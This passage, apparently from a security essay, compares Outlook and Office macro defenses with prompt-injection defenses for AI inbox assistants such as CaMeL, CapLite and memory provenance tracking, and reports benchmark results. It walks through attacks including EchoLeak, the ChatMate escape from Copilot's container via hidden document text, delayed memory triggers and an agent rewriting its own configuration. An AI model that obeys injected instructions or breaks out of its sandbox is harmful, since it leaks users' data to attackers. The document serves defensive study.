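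That was easier in Outlook, where most people rarely had another program send mail for them, so a prompt about it was a sign that something might be wrong. Lemson thought a virus could spread through Outlook as before only if the user kept clicking Yes for each message. An inbox assistant sends mail routinely, so a malicious request would look much like the ones the user had approved that morning, and people who mostly see legitimate requests have good reason to expect another.

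An approval prompt is also less useful against theft than against a worm. A worm has to send many copies to spread, so a user who refuses most of them may stop it. A thief needs only one approval, so a user who makes one mistake in a hundred prompts may still lose the document.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 exposed several gaps that careful reading alone would not close:

- A warning can come too late, as it did in Manus, where the code had already run.
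- There may be no prompt at all, as in EchoLeak and in Embrace The Red's attack on Manus.
- The attack may treat an unrelated reply as consent, as when a word of thanks set off the second step of the Gemini attack.
- The assistant may describe the action misleadingly. If the model writes the text of the prompt, an injected instruction can influence that too, as Barracuda's sample tried to do with a summary.

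The software should build the confirmation prompt from the tool call itself, showing the real recipient, the full text and any attachments, and do nothing until the user answers. An approval should cover only that one call. If the user can click "allow for this session", an injected instruction that arrives later can use the same permission, as a worm could use Outlook's ten-minute approval.

Even a well-designed confirmation prompt becomes less useful the more often it appears. The software could let the assistant write to people in the current conversation without asking, refuse to send confidential files to outsiders, and ask the user only about the cases in between. Outlook similarly blocked Level 1 attachments without giving users a choice, so neither habit nor a persuasive message could lead them to open one with one more click.

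## Switching off automatic execution

The Outlook update of June 2000 also stopped scripts in the body of an HTML message from running, without prompting the user or relying on a list of file types. Microsoft waited until 2022 to do something comparable for macros in documents from the internet, and in the meantime made macros easier to switch on. Makers of inbox assistants face similar decisions about features that act on received mail before the user has decided anything.

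### Scripts in HTML mail

Internet Explorer sorted web pages into zones, each with its own security settings. Outlook displayed HTML mail with the browser's software and, by default, applied the settings of the Internet zone, which covered ordinary websites. Mosher explained that under those settings, a script in a message ran when the user opened the message. Outlook 98 also ran scripts in the preview pane, but Outlook 2000 did not.

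When a script called an ActiveX control that was not marked as safe, Internet Explorer 4 prompted the user and Internet Explorer 5 blocked the call. Neither rule stopped BubbleBoy and Kak, which used a control wrongly marked as safe.

The update moved Outlook to the Restricted sites zone, which has stricter settings. In an interview published on the day of the release, Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president for Office, described this as a fourth protection alongside the blocked attachments and the two kinds of prompt (Microsoft, 2000). The move alone would not have been enough, because the Restricted sites zone still allowed simple scripts and scripts that used controls marked as safe. Microsoft's *Active Scripting Is Enabled By Default for Restricted Zones* acknowledges this as a problem in Windows 2000. The update therefore turned off scripting in that zone too. Mosher thought it worth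 stopping even harmless scripts, because an unexpected pop-up from an email could convince users that they had a virus and keep the help desk busy.

Later versions of Outlook relied less on the zone. According to Microsoft's *OL2002*, Outlook 2002 deactivated scripts and ActiveX controls in messages regardless of the zone setting. A user who wanted to run a script had to open the message, choose "View in Internet Zone" from a menu and click Yes.

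Outlook 2007 switched from the browser's software to Word's for displaying messages. *Word 2007 HTML and CSS Rendering Capabilities in Outlook 2007* (Rajabi and Ehrli, 2006) lists the parts of HTML that Word does not support. Those that Word treats as unknown include the script element, forms, embedded objects and the attributes that start a script when, for example, a page loads or the user clicks something.

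Software without a script interpreter cannot run scripts, whatever its settings, so leaving the interpreter out is a stronger protection than a setting that disables it. An administrator can choose the wrong setting, and malicious code that gets to run can change it, as Melissa did when it lowered Word's macro security.

The change stopped animated pictures from playing in Outlook 2007, and much of the layout that worked on web pages did not work in mail. Designers objected when Microsoft kept Word for Outlook 2010. The company defended the choice in eWeek's *Microsoft Responds to Outlook 2010 HTML Controversy*, partly on the ground that Word could not run web scripts. But few people lost anything they needed. Cornell mentioned developers who might want to send scripts in messages as part of a business application, but Microsoft had advised them against it.

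The ICSA Labs and MessageLabs figures do not count scripts in message bodies separately, so they can't show how many infections this prevented. But a worm that needs a script to run in the message body cannot start in a program that runs no such scripts. The change did nothing about attached files, which Mosher already considered the much greater threat.

### Macros and the "Enable Content" button

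Many companies depended on macros, so Microsoft could not just remove them from Word. It tried several ways of asking the user.

Word 97 displayed a warning when a document contained macros, with buttons to enable or disable them. According to Microsoft's *WD97*, the warning was on by default, but Word skipped it for files in the user's template folders, which it treated as trusted. Concept and Melissa both copied themselves into a template, so the warning was less useful after the first infection.

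Word's warning left users to judge whether a document's macros were safe, and Word could not help them. As O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* points out, Office could detect macro code in a document but could not determine whether the code was dangerous. An ordinary form letter with a macro therefore triggered the same warning as a virus.

Office 2000 introduced security levels, which Microsoft's *How to reduce the chances of macro virus infection in Word* describes:

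- **High:** Word runs only macros with a digital signature from a source the user trusts. It disables unsigned macros and opens the document without any warning.
- **Medium:** Word asks about macros from any source that is not on the user's list of trusted sources.
- **Low:** Word runs all macros.

A digital signature identifies who signed the code and shows whether anyone has changed it since. The High security level was the default, according to O'Reilly. On a computer with that setting, an unsigned macro like Melissa's would not have run, and the user would have had no button to enable it. A company with unsigned macros of its own had to sign them or lower the level.

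The next redesign came with Office 2007. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* says that most users had dismissed macro warnings to get on with their work, and that they usually treated a file from the internet like one from a colleague. Previously, users couldn't get into the document until they answered the warning. Office 2007 opened the document immediately with the macros off and put a notice in a bar above the text. One stated principle was to avoid asking users questions they might not be able to answer.

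The same Microsoft document lists the Office 2007 default as equivalent to the old Medium setting, not High. Users could again enable an unsigned macro by clicking the bar and then choosing to enable it in a window that explained the risk. CERT/CC's *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros* (2016) describes that arrangement as reasonable. Office 2010 reduced these steps to a single "Enable Content" button, according to a timeline of macro malware by the security researcher Lagadec. Over ten years, Microsoft had made the warning less annoying but had also made it easier for users to run a dangerous macro.

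According to Lagadec, macro malware was out of fashion from 2004 to 2013 and returned in 2014. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) offers an explanation for the return. By about 2012, most users had learned not to run program files that came by email. Criminals realized that a few lines of macro code could download and start a program that did the harm. They still had to ask users to press the button that enabled macros.

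Attackers put the request to enable macros in the document itself. SANS Internet Storm Center described a document that carried Vawtrak, a program for stealing bank logins. Its text looked garbled except for a line in red telling the reader to enable macros. SANS added that blocking by file extension didn't help because the attachment was an ordinary Word document. Dridex, another program for stealing bank logins, came in Excel files with macros. *Dridex Malware*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ranks it among the most prevalent financial trojans by 2015.

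Emotet used the same method for years. Its documents were disguised as invoices, delivery notices or information about Covid-19, and in 2020 as a message from Microsoft about upgrading Word, according to TechRadar's *Emotet urges users to upgrade Microsoft Word in latest spam campaign*. In each case the user had to press "Enable Content". CISA's *AA20-280A* (2020) reported roughly 16,000 alerts related to Emotet on US civilian government networks since that July. An alert indicates Emotet activity but not necessarily an infected computer, so we can't infer from the figure how many employees pressed the button.

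Office displayed a warning that it had disabled macros, and the attacker's text gave users a specific reason to turn them back on, such as an invoice or a delivery. Users saw the same warning on harmless files.

### The block on internet macros

On February 7, 2022, Microsoft announced that Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word on Windows would block macros in files from the internet by default. The bar above the document would have a "Learn More" button but none for enabling the macros. To run them, a user would have to save the file, open its properties and tick a box labeled "Unblock". Check Point Research noted that the page linked from "Learn More" also included a warning that no legitimate company would make users open an Excel file to cancel an order.

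Administrators had been able to impose such a block for years. The new default protected people who had no administrator, or whose administrator had not imposed the block.

The first users received the block in April. It disappeared in early July, and people noticed before Microsoft had explained why, according to Kaspersky's *The return of the macro*. Microsoft then said it had withdrawn the block temporarily after user feedback. The rollout resumed on July 27 with clearer instructions for files on shared drives and company websites. Companies on slower update schedules got the block in October 2022 or January 2023.

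Comments under the announcement described the burden on businesses that supplied files to clients. One company made Excel reports for clients and received complaints about the block every day. Another company had bought a signing certificate so that clients' IT departments would accept its financial model. Outlook's restrictions had caused similar trouble in 2000.

#### How Mark of the Web decides the case

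The block depends on Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. The label contains a zone number from the same system that Outlook used for HTML mail. By default, Windows labels only files from zone 3 (the internet) and zone 4 (restricted sites).

When a user opens a labeled file with macros in it, Office makes a series of checks, which Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out:

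1. If the file is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a signature from a publisher trusted on that computer, they run.
3. If the administrator has set a policy on macros, the policy decides.
4. If the user pressed "Enable Content" for this same file before the change, the macros run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

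Office never examines what the macro does, so rewriting the macro doesn't help an attacker. Making the document more convincing doesn't help either, unless it includes instructions for removing the label and someone follows them.

However, a file can lose its label or never receive one. Disks in the older FAT32 format cannot store the label, and files that OneDrive copies to a computer in the background don't have it.

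Mail from colleagues is another gap. In a comment under Microsoft's announcement, a customer reported testing an attachment that arrived from a colleague without the label but had it after being sent outside the company and back. The result varied among recipients. Someone replied that Outlook determines which attachments count as internal. Exempting internal mail spares companies a lot of disruption, but Melissa came from colleagues, and recipients of a modern macro virus that spread the same way could still see the old "Enable Content" button.

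### Macro attachments before and after

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compares what criminals were sending in October 2021 and June 2022, using malicious email campaigns that the company's researchers had analyzed by hand.

| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Office documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
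| ISO files | Up over 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675% |
| HTML files | More than doubled, but still few |

A container file, such as a ZIP or RAR archive or an ISO file (a copy of a whole disc), has other files inside it. A Windows shortcut normally opens a program for the user, but an attacker can make one that starts something harmful.

The percentage increase for shortcuts is so large partly because they had been rare. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71, for example, would produce it. For macros, Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's actual counts, which fell from just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros (the usual kind in Office) in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

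These are counts of campaigns, which can be any size, not of messages or infected computers. A single group can also distort them. For example, campaigns using an older kind of Excel macro jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet had become more active. The group then began trying other file types.

Another difficulty is that Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, before the block resumed and months before many companies had it at all. Failed attacks on protected computers can therefore explain only part of the fall. Proofpoint attributes the change to two Microsoft announcements, one in October 2021 about the older Excel macros and the one in February 2022. That seems plausible, since attackers could read the announcements and had months to prepare. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started doing so after January 2022, and at least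 ten groups had started using shortcut files since February.

Containers appealed to attackers because Windows labeled an ISO file as coming from the internet but did not label the document inside it. A user who opened that document got the old button to enable macros instead of the block. Attackers could also leave out the macro and put a shortcut or a program in the container. Outlook had blocked shortcuts attached directly to emails since 2000, which gave attackers a reason to put them inside another file. OneNote files, which can hold other files inside a page of notes, became popular with criminals the following winter.

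#### A fix, or a detour?

The block may have worked as intended, since it targeted macros in files from the internet and macro campaigns fell by two-thirds. But the figures could also mean that the same criminals delivered the same malware in a different kind of file, leaving users no safer.

Proofpoint's percentages cannot settle this because each has a different starting point and they do not show whether the total number of attacks fell. They are good evidence that established groups switched methods, but weaker evidence on whether the new methods worked as well or whether less capable criminals gave up.

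Check Point Research predicted bypasses when the announcement came out but still thought the block worthwhile. It described a spammer who resented every penny he spent on tools, and imagined how he would react to paying another $300 a year to get around the block. The added cost might make some spammers like him quit, though this is only an argument. A disc image containing a shortcut also requires more of the victim than a Word document does. Each unfamiliar step gives the victim a chance to stop, which lowers the share of copies that take effect.

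Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* reported that defenders also had to write new detection rules and retrain employees who had learned to look out for macros. By 2025, according to ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat*, Proofpoint was finding malicious links four times as often as malicious attachments. Many of those links lead to pages that steal passwords, which attackers can do without running any code on the victim's computer.

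Microsoft's 2022 block on Word macros seems to have been a real but limited improvement. It made the easiest method of the previous eight years much less useful, but it left attackers every other way of getting a user to run a program. Removing scripts from HTML mail was more complete because it took the interpreter out of the mail program, whereas Word kept its interpreter and Microsoft restricted when it could run macros.

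### What starts by itself in an assistant

In an assistant, several ordinary features create an opportunity for automatic execution:

| Feature | What starts it | What the user does if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested summaries | A message arrives, or the user opens it | Asks for a summary of a chosen message |
| Automatic retrieval | The user asks any question | Selects the messages or senders to search |
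| Scheduled triage | A timer | Tells the assistant to sort the mail |
| Memory writes | The model judges that something is worth keeping | Approves each note, or types it |

Switching off one feature does little to stop attacks through the others. In EchoLeak, an employee's question caused Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email, so the attack did not need summaries or a timer. To prevent that, the software would have to limit its search to messages the user had selected, or at least leave out mail from strangers. This would be inconvenient, because people ask an assistant when they don't know which message has the answer.

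Unrequested summaries are probably the easiest automatic feature to give up, because a user who wants a summary can ask for one. The assistant then reads only the mail the user asks it to summarize, though a false summary can still mislead that user.

Scheduled triage is riskier because nobody is watching when it runs. If the assistant can send or delete mail, an injected instruction may take effect overnight. One compromise is to limit scheduled runs to harmless work, such as applying labels, and keep other tools off until the user is present.

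#### Memory and the delayed trigger

If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, an attacker can send it an instruction that takes effect in a later session. Melissa did something similar when it copied itself into Word's global template.

Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence:

*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

The agent first saves text influenced by an attacker to a file. Later, the software reads the file back into the model's context window. The model, influenced by that text, then takes a high-risk action such as sending a message or changing a setting. Days and a lot of unrelated work may separate these steps. No single step need look suspicious, since the agent is allowed to write notes, read them and send messages.

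Researchers found 31 stored files of this kind in three open-source agent programs. Some belonged to a "heartbeat", a routine that regularly checks a task list for anything the agent should do. An attacker who gets a line into such a list doesn't have to wait for the user to ask a question.

Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, which reverses a common assumption in computer security. A line in a file is harmless until the model reads it. The safest place for a switch is therefore between the file and the model. Their proposed defense has four parts:

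- The software records which stored text came from outside, and does not let it return to a model that still has high-risk tools.
- It seals the configuration files that the agent loads at the start of a session.
- It accepts only structured entries into trusted memory, not free-form summaries.
- It takes away high-risk tools after the agent has had to read something from outside.

An inbox assistant might, for example, store a meeting as a date, a time and a list of participants. A stranger could then supply a false time, but the record would have no field for an instruction that the assistant would keep following.

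Zha and Wang prove that, under these rules, text from an attacker cannot complete the sequence, and they report that the defense stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work. The proof assumes that the record of where text came from stays with the text. Mark of the Web failed when a document came out of an ISO file without its label. An assistant could lose the record just as easily by summarizing a stranger's email and saving the summary as its own note. The software therefore has to carry the record over to anything the model writes after reading the email.

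### Off by default, and who can switch it on

A vendor can ship these features switched off, or offer a restricted mode in which the assistant reads mail but cannot browse the web, write to memory or call tools that change anything. The history of macros suggests two conditions for this to work.

The default setting matters more than the existence of the switch. Companies could block macros in files from the internet long before 2022, yet Emotet still infected many computers where nobody had blocked them. An inbox assistant's restricted mode would probably protect the users who need it least if it were deep in a settings menu.

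The other condition is that the switch for turning the feature back on should be in the account settings, away from any text a stranger can write, and a company should be able to lock it. An attacker could claim in an email that a document will display properly only in agent mode, much as Emotet's operators used documents to tell readers to press "Enable Content". A button beside the message would make it easy for the reader to comply.

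The model should not be able to turn automatic execution back on. Melissa lowered Word's security setting because code running in Word had permission to change it. If an assistant can edit its own configuration, an attacker can inject an instruction to leave the restricted mode. The AgentWorm attack on OpenClaw began with the agent rewriting a configuration file.

Even with all automatic actions switched off, the model still has to read whatever a message contains when a user asks about it. Developers have therefore also tried to change how the model responds to what it reads.

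### Marking the message as data

One approach is to mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Developers do this in several ways, some of which go by the name "spotlighting":

- **Delimiters:** The software puts a marker before and after the message and tells the model to follow no instructions between them. If attackers know the marker, they can put a false ending in their own text.
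- **Marks throughout the text:** The software inserts a special character between the words of the message. Every part of the text then shows where it came from, so a false ending is less convincing.
- **Encoding:** The software converts the message into a form that looks nothing like ordinary language, and the model has to decode it. A less capable model may make mistakes, which makes its summaries worse.

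A more thorough version marks the boundary between request and data with reserved tokens, and developers train the model on examples marked this way. The software deletes these tokens from incoming mail so that a stranger cannot forge the boundary.

Ordinary code can delete the tokens every time, but how the model treats the boundary depends on its training. The model still receives the marks and the message as one sequence, and it may follow an instruction from the wrong side of the boundary. Office, by contrast, blocks a macro regardless of how persuasive the document is.

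### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers teach a model the instruction hierarchy, in which a tool's output ranks lowest, by training it on many examples of conflicting instructions. In a typical example, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to do something else. Training rewards the model for summarizing the email without carrying out the order.

The model must also learn not to ignore every instruction in an email, because doing so would leave out much of what the user needs to know. Most requests in an inbox are legitimate, and the user may well want the assistant to act on them. If a colleague writes "please bring the budget figures", a useful assistant mentions the request and perhaps offers to find the figures. The training therefore aims to make the model report requests and let the user decide what to do about them.

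The ranking also depends on the software putting text in the right place. In Zha and Wang's tests, models followed injected text in a stored file more often when the software loaded the file into the user's prompt than when it loaded the file among the developer's instructions, which rank higher. Zha and Wang attribute this to models treating the user's prompt as a direct command and the other material as background. They rated the two placements only as "high" and "lower", without percentages. Of the 31 files they found, 26 went into the user's prompt. In those cases, the software presented possibly hostile text as the user's own words, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have followed it.

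Training of this kind lowers the chance that a model follows an injected instruction, which is the factor *f* in a prompt worm's reproduction number. But the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested on agents in 2026 still succeeded in most trials.

#### Why the number of attempts matters

A developer may report the percentage of tests in which injected instructions succeed against a model, but readers can't interpret that rate without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. For example, if a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the formula used earlier for EchoLeak gives a chance of about 10% that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, and 63% for a hundred. Comparing one product's single-attempt rate with another's rate for a hundred attempts would therefore be badly misleading.

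Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist it again, so sending identical copies helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. An attacker who changes the wording in response to each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Email lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort. If a stranger sends an injected instruction to all 500 employees of a company, and each assistant that reads it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is about 39%.

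## Sandboxes and separated models

Even after training, a model may obey a stranger's message. A sandbox is an environment with few rights, used for opening untrusted content. Its designers assume that the content may take control of whatever program opens it, so they limit what that program can reach.

### Protected View

Blocking macros doesn't stop documents that exploit bugs in Office. Attackers had found ways to build files in the older Office formats that ran hidden code when Office read them, with no macro for the user to allow. Microsoft first responded with a tool that converted a risky file to a newer format and back inside a sandbox. *Protected View in Office 2010*, a post by Vikas, a member of Microsoft's Office security team, says that some files took a long time to convert and some lost part of their layout.

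Office 2010 instead displayed the original file inside a sandbox. In Word, Protected View works like this:

1. Word checks where the file came from. It uses Protected View for files with Mark of the Web, for Outlook attachments and for files whose structure looks wrong.
2. Word starts a second copy of itself with reduced rights, which reads the file and draws the page.
3. The normal copy draws the window and menus around the page. If the restricted copy needs something outside the sandbox, such as a file on the disk, it must ask the normal copy, which can refuse.
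4. The user can read the document but not change it. Pressing "Enable Editing" takes it out of Protected View.

Vikas thought users gained most from the removal of "are you sure" prompts. Outlook used to ask whether an attachment came from a trustworthy source, a question he found extremely hard to answer without seeing the contents. Protected View let people read the document before deciding whether to trust it, and those who only wanted to read it never had to decide.

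Vikas wrote that an attacker would have to get past several other protections and then find a way to break out of the sandbox. Needing a second flaw makes an attack harder but not impossible, so Microsoft's *Office 2010 Application Security* goes too far in claiming that a malicious file "can't get out of the sandbox". Microsoft later added a stricter form of isolation, AppContainer, which *Understanding the Microsoft Office Protected View Sandbox* (Koh, 2015) describes alongside the original sandbox. All the protected documents open in one program share a sandbox, so a file that took it over could presumably read the others.

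Attackers could get out of the sandbox more easily by persuading the user to let them out. An Emotet document that arrived by email would normally have opened in Protected View, so victims had to press "Enable Editing" before they could press "Enable Content". Criminals' return to macros in 2014 may mean that they found people easier to trick than the sandbox was to break, though macros were also easy to write. Attacks that fail inside a sandbox are rarely reported, so we can't work out from infection counts how many Protected View stopped.

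### Attachment detonation

Security companies also use the word "sandbox" for a test environment. Before delivering a message, a mail service can open the attachment in a virtual machine, a disposable simulated computer, and watch what happens. The industry calls this detonation. If the document starts another program or contacts an unfamiliar server, the service can hold the message back. Detonation helps the service decide whether to deliver a file, unlike Protected View, which limits the damage while a person reads it.

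Detonation can catch malware that nobody has seen before, because it relies on what the file does. It would have exposed ILOVEYOU when the worm overwrote pictures. But a file that does nothing suspicious in the test is not necessarily safe. The service may be unable to open a password-protected archive like Bagle's, and some malware stays inactive under observation.

A mail service could test messages in a similar way by giving them to a copy of the assistant with a fake mailbox and watching for attempts to send something. The test would be less reliable than it is for a program, because an injected instruction may depend on a question that the test doesn't include, and a model that ignores the instruction once may follow it the next time.

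### ChatMate and Copilot's code container

Many assistants can write and run programs, for example to build a spreadsheet. They usually do this in a container, a closed-off environment on a server. Researchers at the security company Rubrik found a way out of Microsoft 365 Copilot's container and called the attack ChatMate. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's own account, describes the sequence:

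1. An employee uploads a Word document for an ordinary task. It contains hidden instructions in white text.
2. Copilot follows the instructions and runs the attacker's code in the container.
3. The code gains more rights inside the container, then uses a separate flaw in the cloud software to reach the server underneath.
4. That server has internet access, which the container lacks. The code opens a two-way connection through which the attacker can send prompts to the employee's Copilot session and read the answers.

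The attacker then has the employee's access to company data. At a press briefing in Tokyo, Ori Lahav of Rubrik showed an attacker telling Copilot to transcribe documents containing passwords, while the employee saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded file. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026) covers the briefing and identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, a mistake in how Azure's container software handled file paths. Rubrik reported it in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

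Fiehler called the attack "relatively easy to do", which may be true for someone who already has the working exploit chain. But building that chain required a flaw in Azure that had nothing to do with language models. Microsoft could patch that flaw, but the patch did not stop Copilot from following instructions written in a document.

Lahav said that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older kinds of containment, and that this one exposed more to attack than it needed to. A better container would have stopped ChatMate from reaching the server, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot ran no code for the attacker. EchoLeak was possible because the same model read a stranger's email and had access to the employee's data.

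### One model plans and another reads

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing the assistant between two models, a design he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A "privileged" model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees the mail. A "quarantined" model reads the mail but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "email-summary-1", so the privileged model can have the software show that summary to the user without reading it.

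This design resembles Protected View because the part that handles the dangerous content has few permissions. If a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the only model that reads it cannot forward anything.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the quarantined model's answers in this design can be wrong in ways that help the attacker. If the privileged model's plan uses the quarantined model to look up the address for a document, an injected instruction can make it return the attacker's address, and the document will go there. Separating the models protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next).

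Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), is meant to protect both. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with "capabilities" that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

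When a step produces a value *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, the tags combine like this:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The new value *z* keeps every source of *x* and *y*, so it is untrusted if either of them was. Only people who may read both may read it.

### "Send Bob the file he asked for"

Suppose a colleague, Bob, has emailed to ask for the project schedule, and the user tells the assistant, "Send Bob the file he asked for". This is a simplified version of the example in the CaMeL paper. The privileged model writes a plan to look up Bob's address in the user's contacts, find his latest message, have the quarantined model extract the file name, fetch that file and send it. The values then carry these permissions:

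| Value | Where it comes from | Are all its sources trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's address | The user's contacts | Yes | The user and Bob |
| Bob's message | Received mail | No | The user and Bob |
| File name | The quarantined model, from the message | No | The user and Bob |
| Schedule | The company drive, using the file name | No, because the message determined which file to fetch | The user and Bob |

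The whole project team may read the schedule on the drive, but only the user and Bob may read both the schedule and the file name. Suppose the sending policy requires that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Both conditions hold, so the assistant can send the file without asking the user.

Now suppose someone has taken over Bob's account and changes the message:

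- **It tells the assistant to forward the inbox.** The quarantined model has no tool for this, and the plan has no such step.
- **It asks for the salary list.** The quarantined model returns that file name, and the software fetches the list. Bob is not among its permitted readers, so the policy stops the email.
- **It gives a new address for Bob.** The plan uses the address in the contacts, so this has no effect. If the user had asked the assistant to take the address from the message, the address would carry an untrusted tag, and the software would refuse to send or ask the user first.
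- **It asks for a different file that Bob may read.** The check passes, and the assistant sends the file to Bob's real address. The person who has taken over his account can read it there.

Someone has to write the security policies. Willison was uneasy about any system that relies on users to think about them. CaMeL's designers acknowledged that writing and maintaining policies is a burden, and that requests for approval could tire users.

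Willison also pointed out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model could be a small one running on the user's own computer, so the company running the larger privileged model would see the request but not the mail.

### CaMeL's test results

AgentDojo tests assistants on simulated tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. It measures how many of its 97 ordinary tasks an assistant completes, and how often the attacker succeeds when those tasks are combined with injected instructions.

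*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) summarizes CaMeL's original results as much better security than marking the text or filtering the tools, with a fairly modest loss of completed tasks. Two attacks succeeded in those tests, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user told the assistant to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker had written. In the other, the assistant quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

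Later tests found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) repeated the full benchmark, and Garby and colleagues repeated the banking tasks three times with each model they tested. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 openly available models, most of them small.

| Test | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Ordinary tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw's own design |
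| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | None in the completed runs | 18 of 48 (38%) | 32 of 48 with CaMeL's policy checks off |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 25% on average | 59% with no defense |

*Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. These papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, and adapting someone else's software can make it perform worse. But each one reports that very few attacks succeeded and that CaMeL failed at most of the ordinary tasks.

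The losses have at least two causes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models often wrote programs that would not run, and with one model this happened in 68% of runs. Repeated repairs also raised average token use to 94,000 per run, compared with 28,000 without a defense. Better models may solve this problem. Among three models of the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 23% to 3% as the models grew.

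The other cause is that policy checks can forbid steps a task needs. For example, an assistant cannot pay a bill if the rules prevent it from using anything written on the bill, however good the model is. For this reason, switching on the checks in Garby and colleagues' tests cut completed banking tasks by almost half, even with GPT-5.2.

The low attack rates also need careful interpretation. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of banking task and attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really tested the controls on data.

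### Later designs

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides a tool's result from the planning model only when showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The model can read other results and adjust what it does next, so it does not have to write its whole plan in advance.

CapLite uses ordinary code, not the model, to enforce permissions. Before reading any mail, the model lists the calls that would send or change something. The code later allows each call only if details such as the recipient, amount or file appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite completed 28% of ordinary tasks, using fewer tokens than an assistant with no defense. Given "Send Bob the file he asked for", it would have to ask the user for details, since the request contains neither an address nor a file name.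 Xu and colleagues counted such questions as failures, but they made up only about a tenth of all failures.

Garby and colleagues' assistant, Randori, lets the model mark a particular piece of outside data, such as the contents of a bill, as trusted in its plan. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the assistant to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the option to trust the file, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

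A simpler option, already part of Zha and Wang's defense, is to keep one model and remove its sending tools when it reads untrusted text. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this prevents leaks through injected tool calls, under stated assumptions about how the model behaves. The tools must be removed by the time the model first reads untrusted text and must not be restored, so the assistant cannot reply to a message it has just read. Dongol notes that software refusing every tool call would also pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the assistant still does its job.

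### Gaps in the separation

Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three assistants, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on data. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An injected instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the first assistant included in its request to the assistant that sent messages. That assistant treated the whole request as its user's words and also emailed the data to an outsider.

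The text lost its untrusted tag when one assistant passed it to another, just as files could lose their Mark of the Web. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending outside data separately from the instructions. The lost tag rarely mattered in their tests, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each assistant protected separately and 0.0% with the fix.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler problem with the tags. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL leaves it tagged as public. Anyone who sees the variable can still tell that the balance is high. An injected instruction cannot make the privileged model write this program, because that model never sees the instruction. The example therefore seems to show a gap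 in CaMeL's guarantee more than a usable attack.

Brodt and colleagues note that planning before reading can also fail over several turns if an injected instruction takes effect only after a later event, as in the Gemini attack. The planner is exposed to untrusted text if the software adds a summary of a stranger's email to the history that the planner sees next time.

### False summaries and wrong values

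In Dongol's model of the two-model design, an injected instruction can only corrupt an answer. That is still a serious problem for an inbox assistant because users rely on its answers. A quarantined model can write the kind of false summary requested in Barracuda's phishing sample without any tools, and the software could display it without breaking a rule. The software could at least label the summary as based on a stranger's message.

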